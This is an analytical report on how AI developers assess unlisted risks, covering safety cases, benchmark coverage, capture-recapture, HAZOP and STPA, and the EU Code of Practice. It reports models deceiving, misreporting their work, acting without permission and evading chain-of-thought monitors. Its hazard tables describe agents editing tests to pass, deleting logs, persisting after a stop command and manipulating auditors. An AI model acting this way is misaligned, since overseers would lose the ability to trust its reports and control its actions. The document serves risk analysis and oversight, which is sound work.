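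This supports comparisons between options, which is mostly what the release example needs. It could justify saying that u is smaller for limited release than for full release, but not that it is exactly a fifth as large. The weak point is the choice of which past cases to compare a new model with. A new model resembles earlier models, whose surprises mostly did little damage, but it may also resemble the first examples of other powerful technologies. Past surprises are a better guide to how often new ones will happen than to how bad the worst will be.

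### Margins for risks that analysts missed

Engineers can use past surprises more directly, by comparing the risks they calculated with the risks their systems turned out to have. Allan Benjamin, Homayoon Dezfuli and Chris Everett did this for NASA in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2016), drawing on about 60 years of experience with spacecraft, nuclear reactors and aircraft. They propose that a project keep its calculated risk far enough below the permitted level to leave a margin for risks the analysts don't know about or haven't taken seriously enough.

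The Space Shuttle shows why NASA might want one. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA analysts reassessed the programme in 2011 and concluded that the risk had been about 1 in 10 on the earliest flights, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. On those figures, the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights by a factor of 10 and the managers by a factor of 10,000. The 2011 figures are themselves calculated, but the Shuttle's actual record of two losses in 135 flights is compatible with the engineers' estimate and makes the managers' estimate not credible.

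The arithmetic of a margin is simple. NASA required companies carrying astronauts to the International Space Station to keep the chance of losing a crew to 1 in 270. If the record of similar spacecraft suggested that the true risk on early flights was three times the calculated one, the calculated risk would have to be no more than 1 in 810. (The factor of three is only an illustration.)

In the release example, the expected listed loss from full release after a pass is 50 × 2%, or 1, and full release is best if u is below 6.5. So the developer can release the model if she has good reason to think that total expected harm is less than 7.5 times the listed harm. Before the test, when the listed loss was 5, the limit was 1.5 times.

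But it would be a mistake to keep the factor fixed while reducing the listed harm. Suppose a developer assumes that total harm is always three times listed harm, then repairs faults until listed harm falls from 1 to 0.1. Her estimate of total harm falls from 3 to 0.3, although she has done nothing about unlisted harms. Similarly, in the Ord formula, lowering the stated risk doesn't make the argument behind it any sounder. The margin should depend on how new and complicated the system is and how hurried its builders were, and a developer should not be able to reduce it by passing more tests of the same kind.

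AI developers have little basis for choosing such a factor. NASA could compare calculated and actual risks because engineers had estimated the probability of failure for many systems and then watched them operate for years. Developers of general-purpose models mostly don't publish a probability of serious harm, so nobody can later check how accurate it was. They could start by privately recording an estimate before each release and letting an auditor compare it with what happened.

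### Safety cases that record their own doubts

A margin accounts for doubts with a single number. Another approach is to list the doubts individually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. British regulators have long asked for safety cases in industries such as offshore oil and nuclear power.

The people writing a safety case may look only for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because everybody assumed that a plane with 30 years of service must be safe anyway. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards marked "open" and had not made this clear to its customer, so many of the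 doubts didn't reach the people making the decision in a form they would notice.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed the *Assurance 2.0* method (2020) partly to counter this bias. Authors and reviewers have to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. They attach each defeater to the part of the argument it threatens, then answer it, change the argument, or record it as a remaining doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

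One result in OpenAI's system card shows how this kind of safety case would work, though OpenAI didn't write the card as one. The claim might be that Astra rarely acts outside its authority. The evidence would be OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

A reviewer could object that customers' tasks differ from OpenAI's own. A more troubling defeater is that Astra may be better at avoiding flags. OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's bad behaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would have half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. These percentages are invented, but the defeater gives OpenAI a particular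 reason to measure the real ones, which it could do by planting known examples of misbehaviour and counting how many its monitors catch.

The method doesn't solve the problem of unconceived risks, because assessors can only write down defeaters that somebody has thought of. A reviewer can always object that there is a harm nobody has listed, and no evidence could fully answer that objection. If assessors insisted on an answer, they would never approve a general-purpose model. Assurance 2.0 lets some doubts remain if assessors judge them small enough, so someone still has to make a judgement about u, but they make it in writing, where other people can dispute it.

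### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September because of internal tests of whether the model followed human intentions. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

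OpenAI didn't need a complete list of GPT-6.1's possible harms to decide that these faults were bad enough to hold it back, which is how a failed evaluation is supposed to work. The decision was probably also easier than the release example suggests, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. By holding back its successor, OpenAI gave up only the difference between the two models.

The model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* notes that the original report didn't name them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that safety always involves a trade-off (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). That sounds more like a narrow miss than a disaster, but nobody outside the company can check without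 a published bar.

Less than two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The failing result therefore led to a delay, a different model and a change in how the company trained its models.

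It is less clear that OpenAI fixed the original fault. It held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model described its work to users. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action, so GPT-6.2 may well be an improvement on GPT-6.1, but OpenAI still released a model that was worse at reporting obstacles than GPT-6, which was already on sale.

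thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve. He doesn't measure this. But the signs of test recognition do make a pass by GPT-6.2 weaker evidence than the same pass by GPT-6. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion for cybersecurity at least, since it planned to give the version with fewer cyber refusals only to a small, separately approved group. That is a limited release of the most dangerous abilities alongside a full release of the rest.

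### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in 2023, the company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

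The old pledge treated stopping as the safe choice. The new policy recognizes that stopping could also lead to harm, because a less careful company might get there first. In the release example, holding back is then worth −r instead of zero, where r is the extra harm expected from rivals. Suppose a fail has raised the chance of the listed harm to 50% and u is 4. Limited release is worth −1.8. If r is 3, holding back is worth −3, so limited release is better despite the fail. Full release, at −19, is still far worse than either.

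So rivals can weaken the case for stopping after a failed evaluation, but they don't make it reasonable to ignore the result. However, r is at least as hard to estimate as u, and the company estimating r earns money if the estimate is high. A pledge with no exceptions avoided that conflict of interest, but it risked causing harm if a pause let someone worse take the lead. A policy with an exception for competition would be easier to trust if someone other than the company decided when the exception applied.

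Companies can also try to reduce r directly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep up, and Reuters reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed the idea. If rivals slowed down together, each would lose less by holding back a model that failed its evaluation.

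## How the coverage of a set of safety tests is measured

A developer who argues that the risk from unlisted harms is small needs to show how much its tests covered. Coverage is the share of a stated reference set that the tests reach. The reference set can be a list of risks, behaviours or situations, and the measured coverage depends heavily on which one the developer picks.

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's testers check for both harms on their list, wrong doses and leaked records, but only in English. Their tests cover 100% of the listed harms but only about two-thirds of the customers, because the rest write in Spanish. If a colleague then adds overdose questions to the list, coverage of harms falls to two out of three, even though the chatbot and the tests haven't changed.

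Software testers can report that their tests ran 90% of a program's lines, because the total number of lines is known (though a line that works with one input may fail with another). Nobody can count all the things a general-purpose model might do, so any coverage figure for such a model is the share tested of a list that someone has written, not of everything the model might do.

The benchmark AIR 2024 takes its list of risks from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Of three earlier benchmarks compared with this list, the most comprehensive covered 71% of the detailed risk categories, as Yu and colleagues report. This measure is useful to a company that has to follow those rules. But a benchmark could cover 100% of the list and still miss a harm that the regulators and companies all overlooked.

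The number of tests is an even poorer guide to coverage, because many tests can measure the same thing. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023, of which 95 dealt with toxic content or the misrepresentation of social groups. Of those 95, 23% measured bias through the link between occupation and gender, with gender treated as either male or female. Few covered age, religion or disability.

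The number of tests grew much faster than the range of biases they could detect, partly because researchers and developers reused existing tests. Researchers wrote the Winogender and WinoBias test sets for the narrow problem of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers then used them as tests of social bias in general, and other researchers copied the idea to test image generators.

### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

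Yu and colleagues used the Rumsfeld matrix as their reference set and sorted each benchmark into one of its four categories. To find the benchmarks, they searched preprints and papers from the main machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences for the word "benchmark" near terms such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They read the abstracts and kept papers in English that introduced a safety benchmark. They defined safety broadly, so tests of fairness and privacy counted.

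Two authors tried the coding scheme on 10 items and discussed where they disagreed. All five authors then divided up the benchmarks, and a second author reviewed each set of labels.

| Category | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | 81% |
| Known unknowns | 33 | 16% |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | 2% |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | 1% |

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) came with a statement of the risks they leave out. This omission is probably the easiest problem to fix. The designer of a jailbreak test that uses single messages knows it doesn't cover manipulation over a long conversation, and can add a sentence saying so. That wouldn't improve the test, but it might stop readers from treating a pass as evidence of safety in long conversations.

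The count of 170 known knowns is more reliable than the counts of 5 and 2. The labels depend on judgement, and a reviewer who can see the first coder's answer is more likely to agree with it than one who can't. If 5% of the known knowns (eight or nine benchmarks) were really unknown knowns, the known knowns would still make up 77% of the total, but the unknown knowns would rise from 5 to 13 or 14. Yu and colleagues describe the exact counts as indicative.

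The search also favoured known knowns, because people mostly use the word "benchmark" for fixed tests. In this sample, 89% of the benchmarks used fixed data. The search would miss a company's private red-teaming exercise or a study of what users do with a chatbot. So the count is good evidence that benchmarks rarely test for unknown risks, but much weaker evidence that researchers rarely look for them.

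Yu and colleagues stopped at 210 benchmarks because the last 50 or so had revealed no new patterns in how people design such tests. If the benchmarks came in random order, the rule of three would put the chance that the next one reveals a new pattern at no more than about 6%. That suggests they had seen most of the ways people write benchmarks, but it isn't evidence about how many risks the benchmarks miss.

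### Weighting scores by what people ask

Benchmarks usually treat every category of harm as equally common, although some requests are far more common than others. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The refusal rate is the share of benchmark prompts in a category that the model refuses. Prevalence is the share of real users' queries that belong to the category. In one example, the refusal rates come from AIR 2024 and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged exchanges between people and chatbots. The results are for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

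| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

(As the paper stood in August 2026, its short table of this example had the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content the wrong way round. The refusal rates above come from its longer comparison of models, and the last column follows from the formula.)

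The model failed to refuse sexual prompts about nine times as often as prompts about self-harm. After the correction for how often people make each kind of request, the gap is about a thousandfold, because requests for sexual content are more than a hundred times as common.

The correction assumes that the model refuses real queries as often as it refuses benchmark prompts in the same category, which is doubtful. The benchmark's prompts are mostly machine-written requests for things the rules forbid, while a query that counts as sexual in the chat logs might be for a harmless love scene. AIR 2024 also doesn't count an ambiguous reply as a refusal. So 11,500 probably overestimates the number of harmful answers, though sexual content could still be the most common problem by a wide margin.

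The correction ignores severity, so Yu and colleagues added severity weights in a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a good reply 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation used a platform share of 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. This difference in burden is a good reason for a regulator to look at ChatGPT first, but it doesn't help a parent decide which chatbot is safer for one child.

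The correction can also show a developer which categories have too few test prompts, such as one that makes up 6% of real queries but 0.1% of the test prompts. But it can't be used for an unlisted harm, which has no refusal rate and no category in the chat logs.

### Comparing one list with another

A developer can check its list of harms against other people's. The largest collection is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which the researchers have kept up to date at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents that classify AI risks. Many entries overlap, so there are far fewer distinct risks. The researchers sorted the entries into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, overreliance on AI and environmental harm.

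The average document mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest mentioned one and the broadest 20, so a developer who adopted any one of these lists would have missed at least four. Only 7% of the documents included risks from several AI systems interacting, the category closest to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The welfare of AI systems appeared in just two documents.

A low count isn't necessarily a fault, since someone classifying the risks of language models may have no reason to discuss job losses. The sorting also involved judgement, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. Still, small differences in sorting can't explain a range as wide as 1 to 20.

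Mentioning a risk is also much easier than testing for it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared test questions with the 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that developers should consider under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks. Each question could fall into several of these categories or none.

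| EU category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Collusion with other AI systems | 0 |
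| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The zeros don't mean that nobody tests for these things, because the six benchmarks are mostly general exams. Prandi and colleagues left out specialised tests of dangerous abilities, including a biosecurity test that their own survey found OpenAI and Anthropic using. Google DeepMind's 50 hacking challenges alone outnumber the 31 cyber questions in the table. Prandi and colleagues know that companies run such tests, often in private. They argue that the benchmarks companies most often cite in public can't show that a model meets the EU's requirements, and the results support that.

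Their exact numbers are less convincing. They checked the labelling model against human experts on 597 questions and found good agreement, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But a sample of that size probably included none of the 53 questions labelled as cyber, weapons or autonomy, so it can't show how well the model identifies them.

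At least one large count also looks wrong. The labelling model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, as testing whether a model tends to use its abilities in harmful ways. It is difficult to see how a question about algebra or ancient inscriptions could test that. The check against human experts included only 30 questions from this exam, so a systematic mistake there would barely have affected the overall score.

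Even correct labels can make coverage look broader than it is. Of the hallucination questions, 88,648 come from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, because the labelling model counted wrong answers as hallucinations. Another 813 questions across the six benchmarks are labelled as misalignment, but most ask about ethical theories, and a model that correctly answers questions about the ethics of lying may still lie.

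The low counts in the nearly empty categories are believable, mainly because an exam question gives a model no opportunity to copy itself or evade its supervisors. However, the categories with high counts contain much less evidence than their totals suggest.

Even if every category had plenty of good tests, the list of categories could be too short. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, who reviewed risk assessment techniques from other industries in 2023, warned that taxonomies can suggest false completeness. For example, the 24 subdomains in the MIT repository come from the same documents whose coverage the researchers then measured. If all the documents had overlooked six further subdomains, their average coverage would be 8 out of 30 (27%) instead of 8 out of 24 (33%), and readers could not detect the omission from the repository.

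An area with few entries in a taxonomy is also ambiguous. Ziosi and colleagues warn that where their own list of open problems has few entries, people may not have explored the area enough to describe its problems.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

Two incomplete searches can provide some evidence about what both missed. Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If two-thirds of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about two-thirds of the fish in the lake.

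Suppose two teams test the same chatbot separately. One finds 40 types of failure, the other finds 30, and 20 types are on both lists. The first team found 20 of the other team's 30, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the types there are, its 40 finds imply a total of 60. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the teams have found 50 different types (40 + 30 − 20) of an estimated 60, so about 10 are still missing. This estimate is rough because the counts are small. A standard formula for the margin of error gives a total between about 50 and 70, so anywhere from 0 to about 20 types could be missing.

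Software engineers have used the method for decades. In 1992 Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used the overlap between reviewers' lists to estimate how many faults remained in a software design.

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold if both teams have read the same papers. Suppose a chatbot has 100 types of failure, and researchers have published descriptions of 50 of them. Each team finds 80% of the published types and 20% of the others.

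| | Published types | Unpublished types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Each team finds | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both teams find | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| At least one team finds | 48 | 18 | 66 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. The teams have found 66 types, so they would conclude that about 8 are missing, when 34 actually are. Their overlap is large because they have read the same material, but under the formula a large overlap implies that little is left to find.

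The same problem would affect anyone who used the documents in the MIT repository to estimate how many AI risks nobody has listed. The researchers found 13 of their first 43 documents by following citations, which means many of the lists are far from independent.

Two teams' findings can also overlap too little. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports that organisations seem to choose red-team members to ensure variety in the risks they explore, and that a team's composition can shape what it finds. Variety helps a developer find more failures, but it distorts the estimate. If one team concentrates on hacking and finds 40 failures, and the other concentrates on medical advice and finds 30, they might have only 5 in common. The formula would then give a total of 240, and with no overlap it would give no answer.

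Developers can still use the method if they know which way the error is likely to go. When two teams have similar training and have read the same work, the estimate of how many failures they missed is probably too low. A developer therefore has good reason to keep testing if the estimate is high, but a low estimate is a poor reason to stop, especially because it leaves out any failure that neither team could have recognised.

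Using the method also requires comparing the teams' full lists, but *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found organisations reluctant to share all their results, perhaps because they don't want to give attackers ideas. An outside auditor could compare the lists in confidence and publish only the two totals, the size of the overlap, and a description of who was on each team and what they had read.

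## Finding unlisted risks by structured analysis, and who is required to look

Two teams that have read the same papers tend to miss the same failures. Safety engineers partly address this by taking a description of a system and asking a fixed set of questions about every part of it, including parts nobody was worried about. They then rely less on what comes to mind, and because they work from a description, they can start before the system is built.

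### HAZOP and a coding agent

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team works through the drawings of a plant one section at a time and states what each section is meant to do, such as carry cooling water to a reactor. The team then combines that purpose with each of a list of guidewords: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, other than, early and late. In the cooling example, "no" means the reactor gets no cooling water, and "reverse" means chemicals run back into the water supply. If a deviation from the intended purpose could plausibly happen, the team writes down its causes, its consequences and any existing protection.

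Suppose a company gives an AI coding agent an account on its servers. The agent reads a request, changes the code, runs the tests, asks an engineer to approve anything risky, deploys the change, deletes its temporary files and stops when told to. If the company's engineers brainstormed the risks, they would probably say the agent might delete the customer database, leak passwords, write insecure code or obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Those risks belong on the list, but a HAZOP would add others.

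| Function | Guideword | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | More | The agent asks 80 times a day | The engineer starts approving requests without reading them |
| Ask for approval | Part of | The request mentions a code change but not the deletion that goes with it | The engineer approves a deletion she doesn't know about |
| Run the tests | Other than | The agent edits the tests so that they pass | Faulty code goes live with a clean record |
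| Put the change live | Late | The change goes live after the engineer has gone home for the weekend | Customers live with a fault until Monday |
| Delete temporary files | Early | The agent deletes logs before anyone has read them | Nobody can work out what caused a fault |
| Stop when told | Part of | The agent stops, but a scheduled job it created keeps running | Changes continue after everyone thinks they have ended |
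| Stop when told | Early | The agent stops halfway through moving customer records | Half the records are unreadable |

Four of the seven concern the approval step and the stop command, which are safeguards. Someone could have thought of any of the seven in a brainstorm, but working through the guidewords requires people to ask how safeguards could cause harm. They may not ask this otherwise, because people asked what could go wrong tend to think of safeguards as the answer.

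The drawback is that the work is tedious. Seven functions and nine guidewords produce 63 combinations, many of them meaningless or trivial, and a real agent has far more than seven functions. A tired team can fill in the boxes without thinking much about any of them.

### Fishbone analysis

In a HAZOP, people start from a deviation and work out its consequences. In fishbone analysis, which the Japanese quality engineer Kaoru Ishikawa made popular, they start from a harm and work backwards to its causes. They write the harm at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draw a bone for each broad type of cause. Common types are people, methods, machines, materials, measurement and surroundings.

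Suppose the harm is that customers can't log in for six hours after the coding agent changes something. Under "machines", the team might write that the agent's account can alter the login system, although its work never requires that. Under "materials", they might write that the agent relied on an out-of-date manual, and under "measurement", that the company's alarms track website speed but not failed logins. The team then asks why each of these was the case and adds the answers as smaller bones.

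A fishbone diagram starts with a harm that is already on the list. It can reveal new hazards and new routes to that harm, which testers need to know about, but it won't reveal a new type of harm.

### STPA and the people around the model

Accidents can also happen when every part of a system works as its designers intended. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson at MIT, treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts follow four steps:

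1. List the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands that pass down and the information that comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it could cause a hazard if nobody gave it, if someone gave it wrongly, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or not long enough.
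4. Work out why each unsafe command might happen.

The third step resembles HAZOP's use of guidewords. But the controllers in the diagram can be people, teams or programs, so analysts examine a manager's decision as closely as they examine software.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to steal the company's code. The diagram includes the developers, a human auditor, and other AI models that watch the agent. One command is the security team's order to shut the agent down, and Mylius considers why that order might come late and what would happen if it did. Staff could spot an attempted theft but want to finish an urgent project first, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In other scenarios, a reset of the agent's memory fails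 without anyone noticing, the agent persuades the auditor to trust it, or the agent keeps notes in ordinary files so that information survives the reset.

Two of these scenarios loosely resemble events that happened within a year. Mylius had imagined an agent leaving notes for itself, and OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for each other. Mylius had also imagined a delay caused by commercial pressure, and staff let an evaluation continue after an early alert. These resemblances are only modest evidence for the method, because an analysis that produces many scenarios will usually include a few that resemble later events.

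Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss. The only comparison supporting this is with an earlier safety case for the same scenario. Gaps are easy to find in that safety case because it was a sketch, which Mylius notes was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

The best evidence that STPA is practical comes from outside AI safety. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used it to study the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and knowing about them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the time spent, but the estimate of prevented incidents was made in hindsight, and the trial doesn't show what the engineers would have found in the same time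 without STPA.

Mylius suggests that AI companies run a small trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare the results with what the company's current methods found, and track the cost. The trial would be cheap and would provide the missing comparison.

### Analysing a model by its aspects

HAZOP and STPA both require a description of what the system does, which is hard to write for a general-purpose model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the model's characteristics, which it calls "aspects". It divides them into capabilities, areas of knowledge, affordances (such as access to the internet or to a company's files) and the parts of society that the model might affect.

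Assessors take one aspect at a time, hold the others fixed, and imagine that aspect at the highest level the system could plausibly reach. For the pharmacy chatbot, they might choose memory and suppose the chatbot remembers everything a customer has ever bought. A man who shares an account with his girlfriend could then learn from the chatbot that she has bought a pregnancy test. Assessors who looked only for wrong doses and hacking could miss this harm.

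Wisakanto and colleagues also look separately at harms that come from doing something badly, such as a chatbot giving the wrong dose, and harms that come from doing it well, such as a chatbot being very good at persuading people to buy sleeping pills. They think the second kind is harder to predict and likely to cause more damage, because ordinary tests check for mistakes. A combination could be worse than either, as when a persuasive chatbot is also wrong.

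The work grows quickly when assessors consider combinations of aspects. A list of 30 aspects has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Assessors can work through the pairs, but for larger groups Wisakanto and colleagues recommend relying on threats that people have already catalogued or imagined. Once assessors have an entry, they trace it forwards from the aspect to the harm, or backwards from a harm to the aspects that would make it possible.

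The framework's creators favour breadth over depth because "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. I think this is the right priority for a risk list, since a tester can study an entry more closely later but can't study one that is missing. They don't claim that the list will be complete, but they expect the method to turn up overlooked risks and risks that people can extrapolate from current knowledge. They advise leaving an ample buffer in the risk estimate for those it misses.

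### Whether structure finds more than brainstorming

Decades of use don't show that these methods find more risks than a group of experts talking freely. Most comparisons are between one structured method and another. In 2014, Henry Potts and colleagues compared two methods in workshops held on the same day at a clinic for patients taking blood thinners. In one workshop, the group used a "what if" method with prompts a little like HAZOP's guidewords and found 61 risks. In the other, the group went through the clinic's work step by step, looking for ways each step could fail, and found 72.

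Fewer than half of the risks on each list also appeared on the other. The capture-recapture formula would therefore put the total at 146 or more, though this is probably too high because the two methods direct attention to different things. Neither list overlapped much with the risks the clinic already knew about from staff interviews, board discussions and investigations of past incidents. So structured analysis found new risks but missed some that the clinic had already found through less formal discussion.

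The clinic's result suggests that a developer gains more from using a second method than from using the first one twice as carefully, though one clinic is not enough to show whether structured analysis or brainstorming is better. A developer therefore has good reason to follow a brainstorm with a HAZOP, or to follow a HAZOP by asking the staff what worries them.

### Asking the public and asking language models

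Analysts can also get a different list of harms by asking different people. Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2024) asked 106 people in the United States to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect them and society. The good and bad effects they imagined varied with their backgrounds and attitudes to AI. That supports asking a varied group, though a story can show only that someone thinks a harm is possible.

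Language models can greatly speed up the listing of possible harms. In *AHA!* (2023), Zana Buçinca and colleagues built short scenarios, each pairing an AI system's mistake with a person it might affect, and asked crowd workers and a language model to complete each one by describing a harm. This produced 4,113 descriptions of harms across five uses of AI. The combined list was more diverse than the crowd's or the model's alone.

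Nine responsible AI professionals looked at the results and said the results included harms and affected people they wouldn't have thought of. Some worried that the tool replaced the problem of thinking up harms with the problem of reviewing them. At a minute each, reading 4,113 descriptions takes nearly 69 hours.

Models may be better suited to the routine steps of a structured analysis. Yi Qi and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT carry out STPA on an automatic emergency brake and on a system for managing electricity demand. It was too unreliable without human help, but could do better than the human experts with carefully designed human involvement. Mylius expects the method's small, well-defined steps to make it easier to give work to language models and check it afterwards. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend using language models to suggest hazards, provided that people select from the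 results.

Language models are trained on far more text than any team has read, so they should be good at listing harms that somebody has already described. That would help with most unlisted risks. There is less reason to expect them to identify harms nobody has thought of, and if every company uses the same few models, the companies' lists will become more alike.

### The analyst's picture of the system

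All of these methods depend on the analyst's picture of the system. Analysts can apply guidewords only to functions they have listed, and a diagram of who controls what contains only the controllers that somebody drew. OpenAI meant the agents in its cyber evaluation to run separately, so a HAZOP team working from the design would have found no function called "send messages to other agents". The team might have identified this possibility by applying the guideword "as well as" to "write files", but they would have had to imagine a file serving as a message, and the guideword doesn't help with that.

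The description of the system also goes out of date. If the company in the earlier example lets its coding agent hire other agents, the 63 combinations no longer describe what the agent does. Analysts can correct the description by observing how the system behaves and how people actually use it, then repeating the analysis. Repeating it is faster because the method records which function or command each risk came from, so analysts can see which parts to redo.

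### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Companies have commercial reasons to keep this work short, so it matters whether anyone can require it. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Its official English text on safety is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

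The Code is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

Under Measure 2.1, signatories draw up a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They have to take account of incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. The Code gives examples to draw on, among them major accidents, public mental health, non-human welfare and the concentration of power. Signatories then narrow the list to risks that are systemic. Four risks stay on it whatever they decide:

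- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The first stage is broad, and a company that took it seriously would consider more risks than most published lists include. Risks can drop out when the list is narrowed to systemic risks, which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. For example, a user might rely on a chatbot so heavily that she stops seeing her friends. Public mental health is among the Code's examples, but a company could argue that this risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities because older and weaker chatbots cause the same harm.

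The propensities that the Code tells companies to consider include "colluding" with other AI systems. So a year before OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, the hazard was in a document that OpenAI had signed, which is further evidence that people had already thought of it.

Signatories have to follow a structured process, but Measure 2.1 doesn't prescribe HAZOP, STPA or any other method. Measure 3.1 suggests gathering information about a risk through literature reviews, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with the public, including vulnerable groups. The list uses "and/or", so a company can leave out the public if it thinks other methods are enough.

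Measure 3.2 comes closest to requiring signatories to look for surprises. When they evaluate a model for a systemic risk, they must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But this testing is meant to improve their understanding of a risk they have already identified. A company that has listed cyberattacks must explore what its model does in that area, and may discover something else by chance. The measure doesn't require it to explore without a particular risk in mind.

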